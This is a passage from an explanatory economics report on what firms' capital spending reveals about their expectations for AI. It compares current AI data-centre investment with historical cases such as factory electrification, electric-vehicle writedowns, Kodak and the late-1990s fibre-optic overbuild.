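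For Anthropic, C could be the value of the whole company. If overbuilding and underbuilding would each destroy it, heavy spending makes sense only if the revenue is at least 50% likely to arrive on time. Amodei can be confident about the technology and still think timely revenue is less likely than that. He said that Anthropic was nonetheless buying computing power on a scale comparable to the biggest companies, and accused unnamed rivals of not understanding the risks they were taking. That accusation comes from a competitor, but his own restraint is informative. Zuckerberg may be less sure than Amodei that powerful AI is close and still have reason to spend more.

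Other executives in 2026 justified their spending less as insurance and more by its expected returns. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who wrote in April that AI was not a bubble and that, at least for Amazon, the return on capital would be appealing. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman was confident that his company could use all its planned computing power profitably, but worried about what others were building. In October, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, came closer to the insurance argument when she said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). But she also said that Alphabet could not meet the demand it already had.

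Executives make such statements partly to persuade investors, who prefer a promise of returns to an expensive insurance policy. The change in emphasis may reflect better business in 2026, a more sceptical audience, or both.

### Wealth on the day AI arrives

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds a similar motive into a model of a whole economy. On the day transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and the wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on its wealth on that day, measured by the capital it owns. If household i owns kᵢ and the average household owns K, its share is proportional to

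(kᵢ/K)^λ

The parameter λ sets how much a household's wealth affects the amount of AI labour it gets. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount, and at λ = 1 a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. Higher values bring the economy closer to winner-take-all.

Capital therefore earns its ordinary return and also improves the household's position if AI arrives. Suppose λ is 1 and the AI labour a household would receive is worth ten times its capital. An extra dollar of capital would then bring another $10 of AI labour. If the probability of arrival in the next year is 1%, this adds about 10 cents to the dollar's expected return, leaving risk aversion aside. The household would therefore accept a much lower productive return, even though it thinks AI will almost certainly not arrive in that year. The extra 10 cents is again the probability multiplied by the stakes, so an outsider who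 saw only how much the household saved could not work out either one separately.

Every household reasons the same way, so they all give up consumption to save more, and none gains on the others. Maresca describes this as a form of prisoner's dilemma. The extra capital lowers its productive return, while the competition for position raises interest rates. With λ = 1, households begin by saving about 80% of output. Without the competition, their saving is negative at first because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca admits that the 80% figure is extreme, so the model is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for its numerical estimates.

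The model concerns households, but the mechanism also applies to firms if the companies with the most chips, power and money when transformative AI arrives end up controlling most of it. That is plausible for a short race but less so for a long one, because a firm would have to replace its chips several times before transformative AI arrived. Maresca also fixes the total amount of AI labour and the probable dates of its arrival, so saving can only change who gets it. In reality, investment in data centres adds to the supply of AI and may make it arrive sooner. Some of the spending that the model treats as a wasteful contest would then be productive investment.

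### Managers who follow the herd

A firm's managers also have their own careers to protect. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who want to be known as good forecasters. In their model, good forecasters tend to receive similar information, whereas poor forecasters' information is more random. A manager who invests differently from others therefore risks looking like a poor forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, find that, except in special cases, herding does not require good forecasters to receive similar information, so it could be more common than the original argument implied.

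The insurance formula applies here too, with the manager's losses in place of the firm's. Suppose a chief executive would lose 2 units of reputation by overbuilding along with every competitor, and 10 by being the only one to miss a boom. The executive would want to build whenever the probability of a boom exceeded 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. Shareholders who would lose equally from either mistake would want a probability above 50%. At a probability between 17% and 50%, the firm spends money on building even though its chief executive thinks a boom is unlikely and its shareholders would not want to build.

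If herding is common, then when five companies raise their capex in the same quarter, four of them may be copying the judgement of one. It is hard to tell from the spending alone whether this has happened, because a surge in customer orders would also make all five build at once. The theory fits hired managers best. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he has little reason to fear for his job, though he may still care about his reputation.

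Amodei described a related pressure in a December 2025 remark quoted by Kiplinger. He said that uncertainty about when AI will pay off puts every company, including his own, at risk of overextending itself, and that competition adds "a lot of pressure to push things". He could be describing preemption as well as herding. A firm under this pressure may build too much, and an AI developer may also be tempted to cut safety work.

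### Whether investors and customers impose discipline

Shareholders' objections have not led Alphabet to cut its spending plans, though one might expect lenders and shareholders to stop firms from spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a hunch for long. Lake reports that Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast to as much as $205 billion in July, and its shares fell by more than 6% the next day. Its free cash flow for the second quarter was minus $5.9 billion, the first negative quarter since it went public in 2004.

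Shareholders have good reason to object to insurance spending in particular. Many own shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft through index funds. If Meta's loss from being left behind would mostly be Alphabet's gain, these investors get little from both companies spending to guard against it. L is then much smaller for them than for either company's managers.

Lenders have so far mostly been willing to fund the build-out. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, puts Alphabet's long-term debt at about $98 billion at the end of June, more than four times its level a year earlier. By some estimates, private loans to AI-related companies exceed $200 billion, and many go to smaller cloud operators or to entities set up for a single project. A lender to Alphabet can expect repayment from advertising income even if the AI investment fails,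 so the loan is weak evidence of the lender's view of AI. A small cloud company has no such income, so its lenders have much more reason to check whether customers will come. Lenders should therefore restrain spending most at firms that depend on outside money, which is consistent with Amodei's caution.

Revenue is better evidence that the spending has an ordinary business purpose. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Alphabet's revenue had grown 24% in a year and its cloud revenue 82%. Lake adds that the cloud division's operating profit more than tripled, to $8.8 billion for the quarter. Porat cited this demand in reply to Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who had predicted that cheap Chinese models would destroy much of the capital invested in American AI. She said it was illogical to claim that a company short of capacity could not earn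 a return.

Her reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company can also run out of capacity by charging too little, and Wood was worried about future prices. Even so, profits that triple in a year are strong evidence that Alphabet isn't building only out of fear.

Strong revenue also makes the spending weaker evidence that firms expect transformative AI. Suppose ordinary customers would pay for $150 billion of a $200 billion build-out whether or not transformative AI arrives. Only $50 billion is then at risk, and with L still at $2 trillion, the minimum probability falls from 9% to about 2%. Even managers who thought transformative AI very unlikely could then approve the whole amount.

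## How did established firms invest when electricity replaced their technology?

American factory owners could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but steam still drove most of their machinery in 1900, and manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. The episode is a useful test of revealed preference because we know how it ended. Owners who spent little on electricity in 1900 may have doubted its value, or may have expected much from it but had good reason to wait.

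### From line shafts to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains how this arrangement constrained the owner. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

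At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In 1895, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor.

Group drive, which spread in the 1890s, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors serving perhaps 40 workshops. Owners could stop one group without stopping the others, and typically used 20–25% less coal. But energy made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

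Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It usually cost somewhat more to install, because each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Together, the motors often had five to seven times the capacity that group drive needed. But owners could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and could run cranes through the space the shafts had occupied. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same machines, space and workers. Those reports probably overstate the technology's benefits, since disappointed owners had less reason to describe their experience to a technical society.

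Firms needed a different building to get the largest gains from electricity. Steam factories often had many floors around a central engine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the single-storey factories that unit drive (a separate motor for each machine) made possible, where materials moved in a line and walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. An owner who put motors into an old mill got only part of this benefit.

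The machines also had to change, because toolmakers had designed them for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Devine concludes that machines designed specifically for unit drive were probably not in wide use until after the First World War.

### When the productivity gain came

The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The third column, calculated from his totals for power capacity, is an estimate of how much of each decade's net increase was electric.

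| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Electric share of net capacity added in the previous decade | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | – | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | at most 12% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | about half | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | over 53% | about all | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | more than all, as other capacity shrank | 322 | 75 |

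Output per hour grew by 12–15% in each of the three decades before 1919, and then by 72% in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital had been falling for 40 years, and then rose by about half. David and Wright find the same break in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. It grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably common to most factories.

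Electricity fits that description, but so do other changes. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose 50–70% relative to general prices between about 1910 and the early 1920s, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* also discusses the rise of large companies run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s, for example, Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4 days.

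Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites studies that attribute between a quarter and half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity to electrification. The delay in productivity growth was therefore partly a delay in other sources of growth.

### Why an owner might keep the steam engine

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s largely to steam and water-power equipment that still worked and was unprofitable to replace. Suppose a steam factory costs $500,000 a year to run and an electric factory with the same output costs $450,000. Either costs $1 million to build, which at 10% interest adds $100,000 a year. Someone building a first factory should choose electricity, which saves $50,000 a year at no extra building cost. But an owner whose working steam factory has no resale value would have to pay $100,000 a year in interest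 to save $50,000 by switching, and so should keep the steam factory until it wears out or the saving doubles. The two should invest differently even if they have the same expectations of electricity.

If the owner is also unsure how electric power will develop, the required saving is even larger, for the same reason that the investment threshold exceeds a project's cost.

Even a modest switching cost can deter established firms from adopting a new technology, as the earlier change from water to steam power shows. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) traced American flour and lumber mills through the censuses of 1850 to 1880 in *Gaining Steam*. New mills were four times more likely to use steam than existing water-powered mills were. In the model they fitted to these data, switching to steam cost a mill about two months of revenue, and about 90% of that was sunk investment in water equipment.

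Many small new mills chose water power for its low fixed costs and then became incumbents with water equipment of their own, so new firms did not solve the problem. Only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, so most of the mills that stuck with water power were fairly young. Switching to steam left the rest of the milling process largely unchanged, but factory owners who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to rearrange or rebuild the factory, so they probably faced higher costs.

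Damron provides similar evidence for electricity from 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that adopted electricity raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better-run mills may have been more likely to electrify fully, which would exaggerate the contrast between full and partial adoption. The contrast still fits the view that owners gained little by adding motors to an old system.

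New mills adopted electricity before old ones did. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Among the older mills, those using steam were more likely to switch than those using water power, which cost very little to run. A mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would switch, so the late adopters were not simply badly managed firms.

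Damron also suggests that some owners could not raise the money to adopt electricity. In 1915, corporations outside the textile industry were 26 percentage points more likely than individual owners to use it. But the gap falls to about three points between firms in the same industry with similar amounts of capital, so this is weak evidence that owners lacked finance.

### Cheaper power and learning

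An early adopter also risked buying the wrong electrical equipment. Factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909 but only 43% in 1919, and bought the rest from utilities. Steam turbines and larger networks had made central power stations much more efficient, and David and Wright date a substantial fall in real electricity rates to the years after 1914–17. An owner who installed generators in 1905 could find them unnecessary ten years later because a utility could supply the power. Devine notes that utilities found it harder to sell to firms that already generated their own electricity than to firms building new factories. Some early adopters of electricity had thus become incumbents with old equipment to protect.

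Owners and workers also had to learn how to use electricity. In a 2007 model of the transition, the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe assume that factories become more productive as they gain experience with a technology. A new electric factory starts with better technology but little experience using it, while an old factory has decades of experience with steam. Their model reproduces the slow spread of electricity and the late productivity gain. But they find that a new technology spreads this slowly only if people have accumulated a lot of knowledge about the old one, so later technologies won't necessarily take as long as electricity did.

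Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge the idea that factories needed decades to benefit from electricity. They compare industries that needed a lot of power before electrification with industries that needed little, and find that the productivity gap grew faster in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant, where power was cheap. In those counties, labour productivity in a power-intensive industry had gained an extra 4% by 1900 and about 11% by 1920. When they compare industries without regard to location, no clear gain appears until 1930.

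They conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity, not the need to reorganise. Factories near hydropower reorganised quickly. Within about ten years, power-intensive industries there used more capital per worker and employed people in a wider range of occupations.

The estimate for 1900 is less secure than the one for 1920 because it relies on a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants, and the only figures for electricity use by county and industry are from 1920. Even so, the study changes how we should interpret the national delay. Owners without cheap power had little to gain from electricity, whatever the condition of their steam engines, while owners with cheap power still had to decide whether to scrap working equipment. There are signs of both problems in Damron's mills and factories. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity,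 and new mills adopted it sooner than old ones.

### What an observer would have concluded in 1900

According to History News Network's account of *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Factory owners had increased their total power capacity by 68% since 1889, but at most 12% of the increase was electric. This spending suggested that manufacturers expected little from electric power, and an observer who projected it forward would have badly underestimated the technology.

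That conclusion would have been partly right about their beliefs. Devine finds that until the 1890s most manufacturers thought of electricity only as a good way to carry power to a factory. During that decade, most engineers advised against giving any but the largest machines their own motors. Some owners were waiting sensibly, and others had not yet understood what electricity could do. We cannot tell from their total spending how many owners were in each group.

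The observer would have learned more from firms that had no old equipment to scrap. A textile company in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's plan to power its new mill with 17 motors, although it was the most expensive bid. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with shafts. The printing industry was also informative, since it already got most of its power from electricity by 1900. However, we pick out these cases knowing that electricity succeeded. Enthusiasts also build new factories around technologies that fail, so an observer in 1900 could reasonably have treated these cases as a reason to raise a low estimate of electricity's prospects, but not as proof.

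New purchases also showed the shift to electricity earlier than the total stock did. By 1909, electric motors still made up less than a quarter of total capacity but about half of the capacity added since 1899. The later figures overstate the change somewhat, because unit drive needs more motor capacity to do the same work.

Suppliers of electricity invested much more boldly than their customers. For the Columbia mill, General Electric built motors at least six times as powerful as any it had made before. Large-scale power generation began at Niagara Falls in 1895, when motors drove only a tiny part of American industry. Fiszbein and colleagues find that by then about 10% of manufacturing patents mentioned electricity. After about 1914, utilities had more generating capacity than all other industrial establishments combined.

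A utility could profit from a new power station even if most manufacturers kept their steam engines, so not all of this investment was a forecast about factories. In many places, street lighting and urban transport were the leading sources of demand for purchased electricity. The Edison company encouraged the use of motors because its generators had spare capacity during the day, when few people needed lights.

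Some suppliers' spending depended more directly on factory demand. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free. Around the same time, the Southern Power Company began investing in southern cotton mills to win their business. Both companies would lose money if the factories and mills stopped buying power, so this spending is better evidence of what they expected than a new power station, which could also supply streetlights. It also made adoption more likely by making electricity cheaper and easier to use, which is partly why suppliers looked far-sighted by the 1920s.

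### Carmakers that moved early

Factory owners were slow to invest in electricity, whereas many established carmakers committed money to electric vehicles before most of their customers wanted one. In 2021, General Motors planned to spend $35 billion on electric and self-driving vehicles by 2025. In 2022, Ford announced that it would spend more than $50 billion on electric vehicles by 2026. An outsider would have inferred that their managers expected rapid change. Between October 2025 and February 2026, three large carmakers announced heavy losses on such plans.

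| Company | Announced | Charges | Reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | October 2025 and January 2026 | $1.6bn, then $6bn | End of US tax incentives for buyers, weaker emissions rules, slower demand |
| Ford | December 2025 | about $19.5bn | Lower demand than expected, high costs, changes in regulation |
| Stellantis | February 2026 | about €22bn | Overestimated the speed of the shift to electric vehicles; poor execution |

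The sums are not directly comparable. They combine lower valuations of factories and equipment with payments for cancelled contracts, and the Stellantis figure also includes the costs of warranties and job cuts.

Policy changed abruptly. Congress ended the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric car buyers, effective after September 2025, and the government relaxed the rules that had pushed carmakers to sell electric cars. A plan that was profitable under the old policies could lose money under the new ones, even if managers had judged the technology and the customers correctly.

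But policy cannot explain all of the losses. Ford's electric-vehicle division lost $4.7 billion in 2023 and $5.1 billion in 2024, while the tax credit was still available. Ford had misjudged how many people would pay enough for its electric models and how cheaply it could make them. The second mistake was partly about technology, because a large pickup truck needs a large, expensive battery. Executives also have an incentive to blame the government instead of their own products. Stellantis's chief executive took over in 2025, and so had less reason to defend the old plans and more reason to write them off at once.

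The three carmakers mainly misjudged how fast the change would happen and which customers, prices and rules would come with it. None of them claimed that electric cars did not work. The International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million sold worldwide in 2024, over a fifth of all new cars, with well over half of them sold in China. An investor can be right that a technology will spread and still lose billions by misjudging which models to build and for which market.

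Carmakers' early spending on electric vehicles reflected expected regulation as well as expected sales, so it did not show how strongly managers believed in consumer demand. Emissions rules gave carmakers a reason to build electric vehicles, or buy credits from a company that did, even if they doubted that many people wanted the vehicles. Some of the equipment also had other uses. Ford planned to use battery capacity in Kentucky to make storage systems for data centres and the electric grid, which reduced its potential losses.

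The carmakers may have been less certain of rapid change than their spending suggested, just as many of the factory owners may have been less sceptical than theirs suggested. The timing of an incumbent's investment depends on its managers' beliefs, but also on the cost of replacing what the firm already owns and on whether suppliers, customers and governments have made the other changes the new technology needs.

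## How did established firms invest when digital technology threatened them?

Factory owners who kept their steam engines were protecting equipment. Many firms threatened by digital technology had more to lose, because the new product would take sales from a profitable old one and make much of their engineers' knowledge obsolete. Economists and management researchers have offered different explanations for how such firms invested. These explanations matter for revealed preference because each implies something different about what the managers believed.

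### Protecting a product that still sells

Between 1981 and 1998, hard disk makers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, and new firms generally switched sooner than established ones. Igami (2017) asks why in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*. An incumbent that launches the new drive loses sales of its old one, which economists call cannibalisation. But it may also want to launch early to forestall rivals, and its costs may be higher or lower than an entrant's.

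An invented example shows how these motives compete. Suppose an incumbent earns 60 a year from old drives and would earn 100 in total if it also sold the new one, before a launch cost equivalent to 45 a year. Launching would add only 40, so the incumbent should not launch. An entrant would earn 50 from the new drive and has no old sales to lose, so it should launch. Now suppose the entrant's arrival would cut the incumbent's profit to 20. If launching first would keep the entrant out, the incumbent would earn 100 instead of 20, so it should launch. If the entrant would come anyway, and launching would only raise the incumbent's profit from 20 to 45, the gain of 25 would not cover the launch cost, so the incumbent should stay with its old drives.

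Igami compiled a record of the industry's firms from trade publications and used it to estimate a model in which each firm weighs these considerations and anticipates its rivals' moves. Incumbents turned out to have a substantial cost advantage over entrants and strong reasons to preempt them, but they were still slower. Cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap. A draft of the paper (Igami 2013) put the figure at 51%, so the estimate depends somewhat on how the model is specified.

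If this is right, an incumbent could be confident that the smaller drive would win and still delay making it. However, the model assumes that managers reason sensibly about the future. It can measure how much cannibalisation would slow such managers, but it cannot rule out that some real managers misjudged the new drive.

### Investing without understanding

Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, warns that testing only for economic incentives can mislead when a firm's organisation also affects how well it innovates. She studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that position a circuit pattern over a silicon wafer and expose the wafer to light. Over two years of field research, she gathered the cost and sales of every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people.

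The leading firm changed with every new generation of machine. The table gives shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986, when the second generation of steppers was still new.

| Generation | Leading firm | Its share | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% | none listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 21% |
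| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | 12% |

In nearly every case the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation. Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, was the first to offer a machine that could also work in proximity mode, with a small gap between the pattern and the wafer. The accuracy of that gap, which hardly mattered in a contact aligner, was critical in proximity mode, but Kasper made only slight changes to the mechanism that set it. When customers complained, Kasper blamed errors elsewhere in their manufacturing process, because such errors had caused most problems with its older machines. Its engineers then examined Canon's much better machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

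Henderson calls an innovation radical in the economic sense if it displaces the old product, and in the organisational sense if it makes a firm's existing knowledge much less useful. The two usually go together. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, every innovation in her data was incremental economically, but some were radical organisationally, so she could examine the effect of lost knowledge separately from that of lost sales. Incumbents invested more than entrants in ordinary improvements, as economic theory predicts, but their research was less productive when the innovation made their knowledge obsolete.

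Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2013), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, quote Henderson's conclusion that incumbents seem to have rationally expected their research to be less productive, and so invested no more than entrants in organisationally radical innovations. Low spending of this kind reflects a firm's doubt about its own abilities and is weak evidence of what it expects from the technology. Kasper, by contrast, invested in the right technology without understanding what made it valuable.

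Clark Gilbert found a related problem in case studies of eight newspaper organisations and their online businesses, published in 2005 as *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*. He distinguishes resource rigidity, the failure to change what an organisation spends money on, from routine rigidity, the failure to change how it uses that money. Managers who saw the internet as a threat to the newspaper became willing to spend on it. But the same fear made them centralise decisions, experiment less and rely on what they already had, so they tended to reproduce the printed newspaper online. Setting up a separate online business helped, because its staff could treat the internet as an opportunity while the parent company, which still saw a threat, kept funding them.

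Gilbert's eight cases can show how such a process works, but not how common it is. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate the study in bookselling and telecommunications and found important anomalies. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, ESCP business school's digest of the replication, managers who perceived a loss invested more only when they felt they had a medium degree of control over events. The prospect of a gain could also lead managers to invest if they felt in control. A sudden increase in an incumbent's digital budget could therefore come from fear or from confidence. Gilbert's more useful finding for an outside observer is that the size of the budget does not show whether the firm has changed how it works.

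### Kodak

Kodak made most of its money from photographic film, which digital cameras would make unnecessary. A Kodak engineer built the first digital camera in 1975, so its managers had early warning. Wu and colleagues calculate that by the early 1990s, 40–50% of the company's patents concerned digital technology. Kodak still filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. Polaroid, which sold instant film, was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989 and went bankrupt in 2001.

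Wu and colleagues think the direction of this investment matters as much as its size. Kodak's complementary assets, the resources a firm needs to profit from its technology, included film factories, relationships with retailers and a network of photo-processing shops. Many were useful only with film, so in the early 1990s Kodak promoted hybrids such as Photo CD, where customers took pictures on film and a shop scanned them onto a disc.

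That choice can be rational even for a firm that thinks the hybrid will probably lose. Suppose a film company and a computer company both believe that customers will accept a hybrid with probability 40% and a fully digital product with probability 60%. A successful digital product earns either company 100. A successful hybrid earns the computer company 100 but earns the film company 200, because the film company also sells film and processing. The film company expects 80 from the hybrid and 60 from the digital product, so it chooses the hybrid. The computer company expects 40 from the hybrid and 60 from the digital product, so it goes fully digital.

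Accounts differ on whether more digital investment would have saved Kodak. One view is that the company did too little too late, and should have sacrificed film sales sooner. Wu and colleagues' account suggests that spending more on hybrids would have wasted the money. They also acknowledge a less flattering explanation, which the economist Michael Jensen proposed for incumbents in general: managers spend retained profits on a new technology to keep their company alive, even when shareholders would be better off receiving the cash.

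The later history of the camera business suggests that a bolder move into digital cameras would not have been enough to save Kodak. Kodak became a leading seller of digital cameras in the United States in the mid-2000s, but it faced electronics companies in a business with thin margins, and phones then took most of the market. Its Japanese rival Fujifilm survived largely by applying its knowledge of film chemistry to other products, such as films for flat screens. Kodak might have done the same, or returned more money to its owners. A firm can be certain that a technology will succeed and still expect to get back only 60 cents of each dollar it invests. Its managers would then be right to invest little, so an outsider could not conclude from their low spending that they had failed to see the change coming.

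### Share prices that fell before the technology spread

Investors may also foresee that incumbents will handle a new technology badly. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) use this to explain why American share prices fell so far in the early 1970s and stayed low for about a decade. In a working-paper version (2000), they report that the stock market was worth more than gross domestic product (GDP) in 1972, only 45% of GDP by 1974, and more than twice GDP by 2000.

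Their explanation is that by early 1973 investors expected information technology to transform business and expected the companies then on the stock market to resist it. The firms that would bring in the technology mostly joined the market after the mid-1980s, so share prices did not yet include their future profits. Takeovers replaced managers who resisted, but too slowly.

Such a belief can greatly affect share prices even if the technology is years away. Suppose investors expect an incumbent's profits to grow by 5% a year forever, and discount them at 10%. If they then learn that new firms will take all of its business in 12 years, the company's value falls by 57% at once, although its current profits have not changed. If investors expected no growth in profits, the same news would lower its value by only 32%, because less of the value would lie in the distant future.

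This fits the size of the fall, but other explanations might too, such as the sharp rise in the oil price in 1973–74. Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that none of the alternatives they consider (oil, greater volatility or a bubble) can explain all the facts that their theory does. But they infer what investors foresaw mainly from the share prices they want to explain. Their theory also assumes a lot of foresight, since investors would have had to price in, by 1973, a change that became widespread more than ten years later.

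If Hobijn and Jovanovic are right, the incumbents' share prices were low because investors expected information technology to change a great deal and these firms to lose by it. The firms' managers invested little in the technology, which suggests that they expected little to change.

### The fibre-optic overbuild

American telecommunications companies made the opposite mistake in the late 1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened markets to new competitors just as the public was discovering the internet. The industry's capital spending grew by 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, more than tripling. By a common estimate, the companies invested over $500 billion in those years, mostly borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks.

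Many established firms relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, promoted the figure, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. It had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but in 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was only about doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only about eightfold at the rate they found.

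Better equipment made the surplus worse by letting each strand of fibre carry far more data, and the cost of additional bandwidth fell by about 54% a year. If prices fell as fast as costs, a network whose traffic doubled in a year would have earned 8% less revenue than the year before. A company could therefore have been right that demand would grow extremely fast and still have been unable to repay its debts.

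Some carriers left more than 90% of their fibre "dark", with no equipment sending light through it. This figure exaggerates the waste. Digging accounts for most of the cost of a cable route, so it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. But several companies also dug parallel routes between the same cities. strategy+business' *Irrational Exuberance* describes how redundant networks outgrew demand first in long-distance fibre, then in local networks and later in wireless, and attributes this to myths about demand, poor forecasts and the way companies raised money. Stock analysts gave managers another reason to build by judging carriers partly on how much fibre they owned.

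Orders for telecommunications equipment fell sharply after 2000. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* disputes the usual emphasis on executives who misled the market and puts more of the blame on the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. The institute generally opposes regulation, so this conclusion is unsurprising. Bad regulation could have worsened the crash, but it doesn't explain why companies planned for traffic that didn't exist.

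New owners bought fibre networks for a fraction of their cost, and the growth of online video eventually filled much of the spare capacity. The builders correctly expected demand to grow, but they expected it too soon, overestimated what customers would pay for each unit of capacity, and underestimated how many competitors they would face.

### Building past an unknown limit

Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004) argue in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* that sensible firms could have overbuilt on this scale, even though it looks foolish in hindsight. In their model, a new market has room for a limited amount of capacity, and firms can discover the limit only by exceeding it. Every unit sells at a fixed price until total capacity exceeds the limit, at which point the price collapses and building stops.

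Before the crash, firms know only that demand has absorbed everything built so far. They keep adding capacity, n, until

cost of a new unit = β × v × S

Here v is what a unit will be worth next year if demand holds up, β converts that into today's money, and S is the probability that demand will absorb the additional capacity, given that it has absorbed the existing capacity. Barbarino and Jovanovic assume that most new markets turn out small and a few become enormous. With the distribution they choose,

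S = (k/(k + n))^ρ

The estimated ρ for telecommunications is 0.57. At that value, adding 10 units of capacity carries about a 5% risk of exceeding demand if the industry already has 100 units, but only about 0.6% if it has 1,000. A market that has already grown large is probably one of the rare enormous ones, so each success is a good reason for more optimism. Share prices therefore rise even though income per unit of capacity has not changed, and an outsider could easily mistake this for a bubble.

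Suppose a unit of capacity costs 100 and is worth 150 in today's money if demand holds and nothing otherwise. Building is worthwhile if the probability that demand holds is above 67%. With ρ at 0.57, the probability that demand will absorb a doubling of capacity is almost exactly that. Firms could therefore reasonably double the industry's capacity while accepting a one-in-three chance of losing the whole investment. If they did so four times, the chance of at least one crash would be about 79%, even though each doubling was a fair bet when they made it.

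Barbarino and Jovanovic go further and conclude that telecommunications capacity grew too slowly, even though faster growth would have brought the crash forward. A firm that builds capacity helps to show its competitors how large the market is. Because it cannot charge them for this information, it builds less than would be best for the industry and its customers as a whole.

That conclusion relies on the model more than the data justify. Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted it to the sales and share prices of listed communications companies, including broadcasters and cable television, from the early 1970s to 1999. They chose the parameters to match the data's averages, so a reasonable fit is only weak evidence for the model. It also underpredicts growth in the late 1990s, the period that most needs explaining. They set the risk of a crash at about 4% a year, but the averages they report imply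 about 1%, so the numbers above are better treated as illustrations than as measurements.

The assumptions also favor the builders. Every firm in the model knows how much capacity exists and whether demand has absorbed it, whereas real carriers used badly wrong traffic figures and could overlook how much their rivals were building. The model's firms are too small to race one another for customers, so it leaves out preemption, which can cause genuine waste. Because building stops as soon as capacity exceeds demand, the surplus is never larger than one year's construction.

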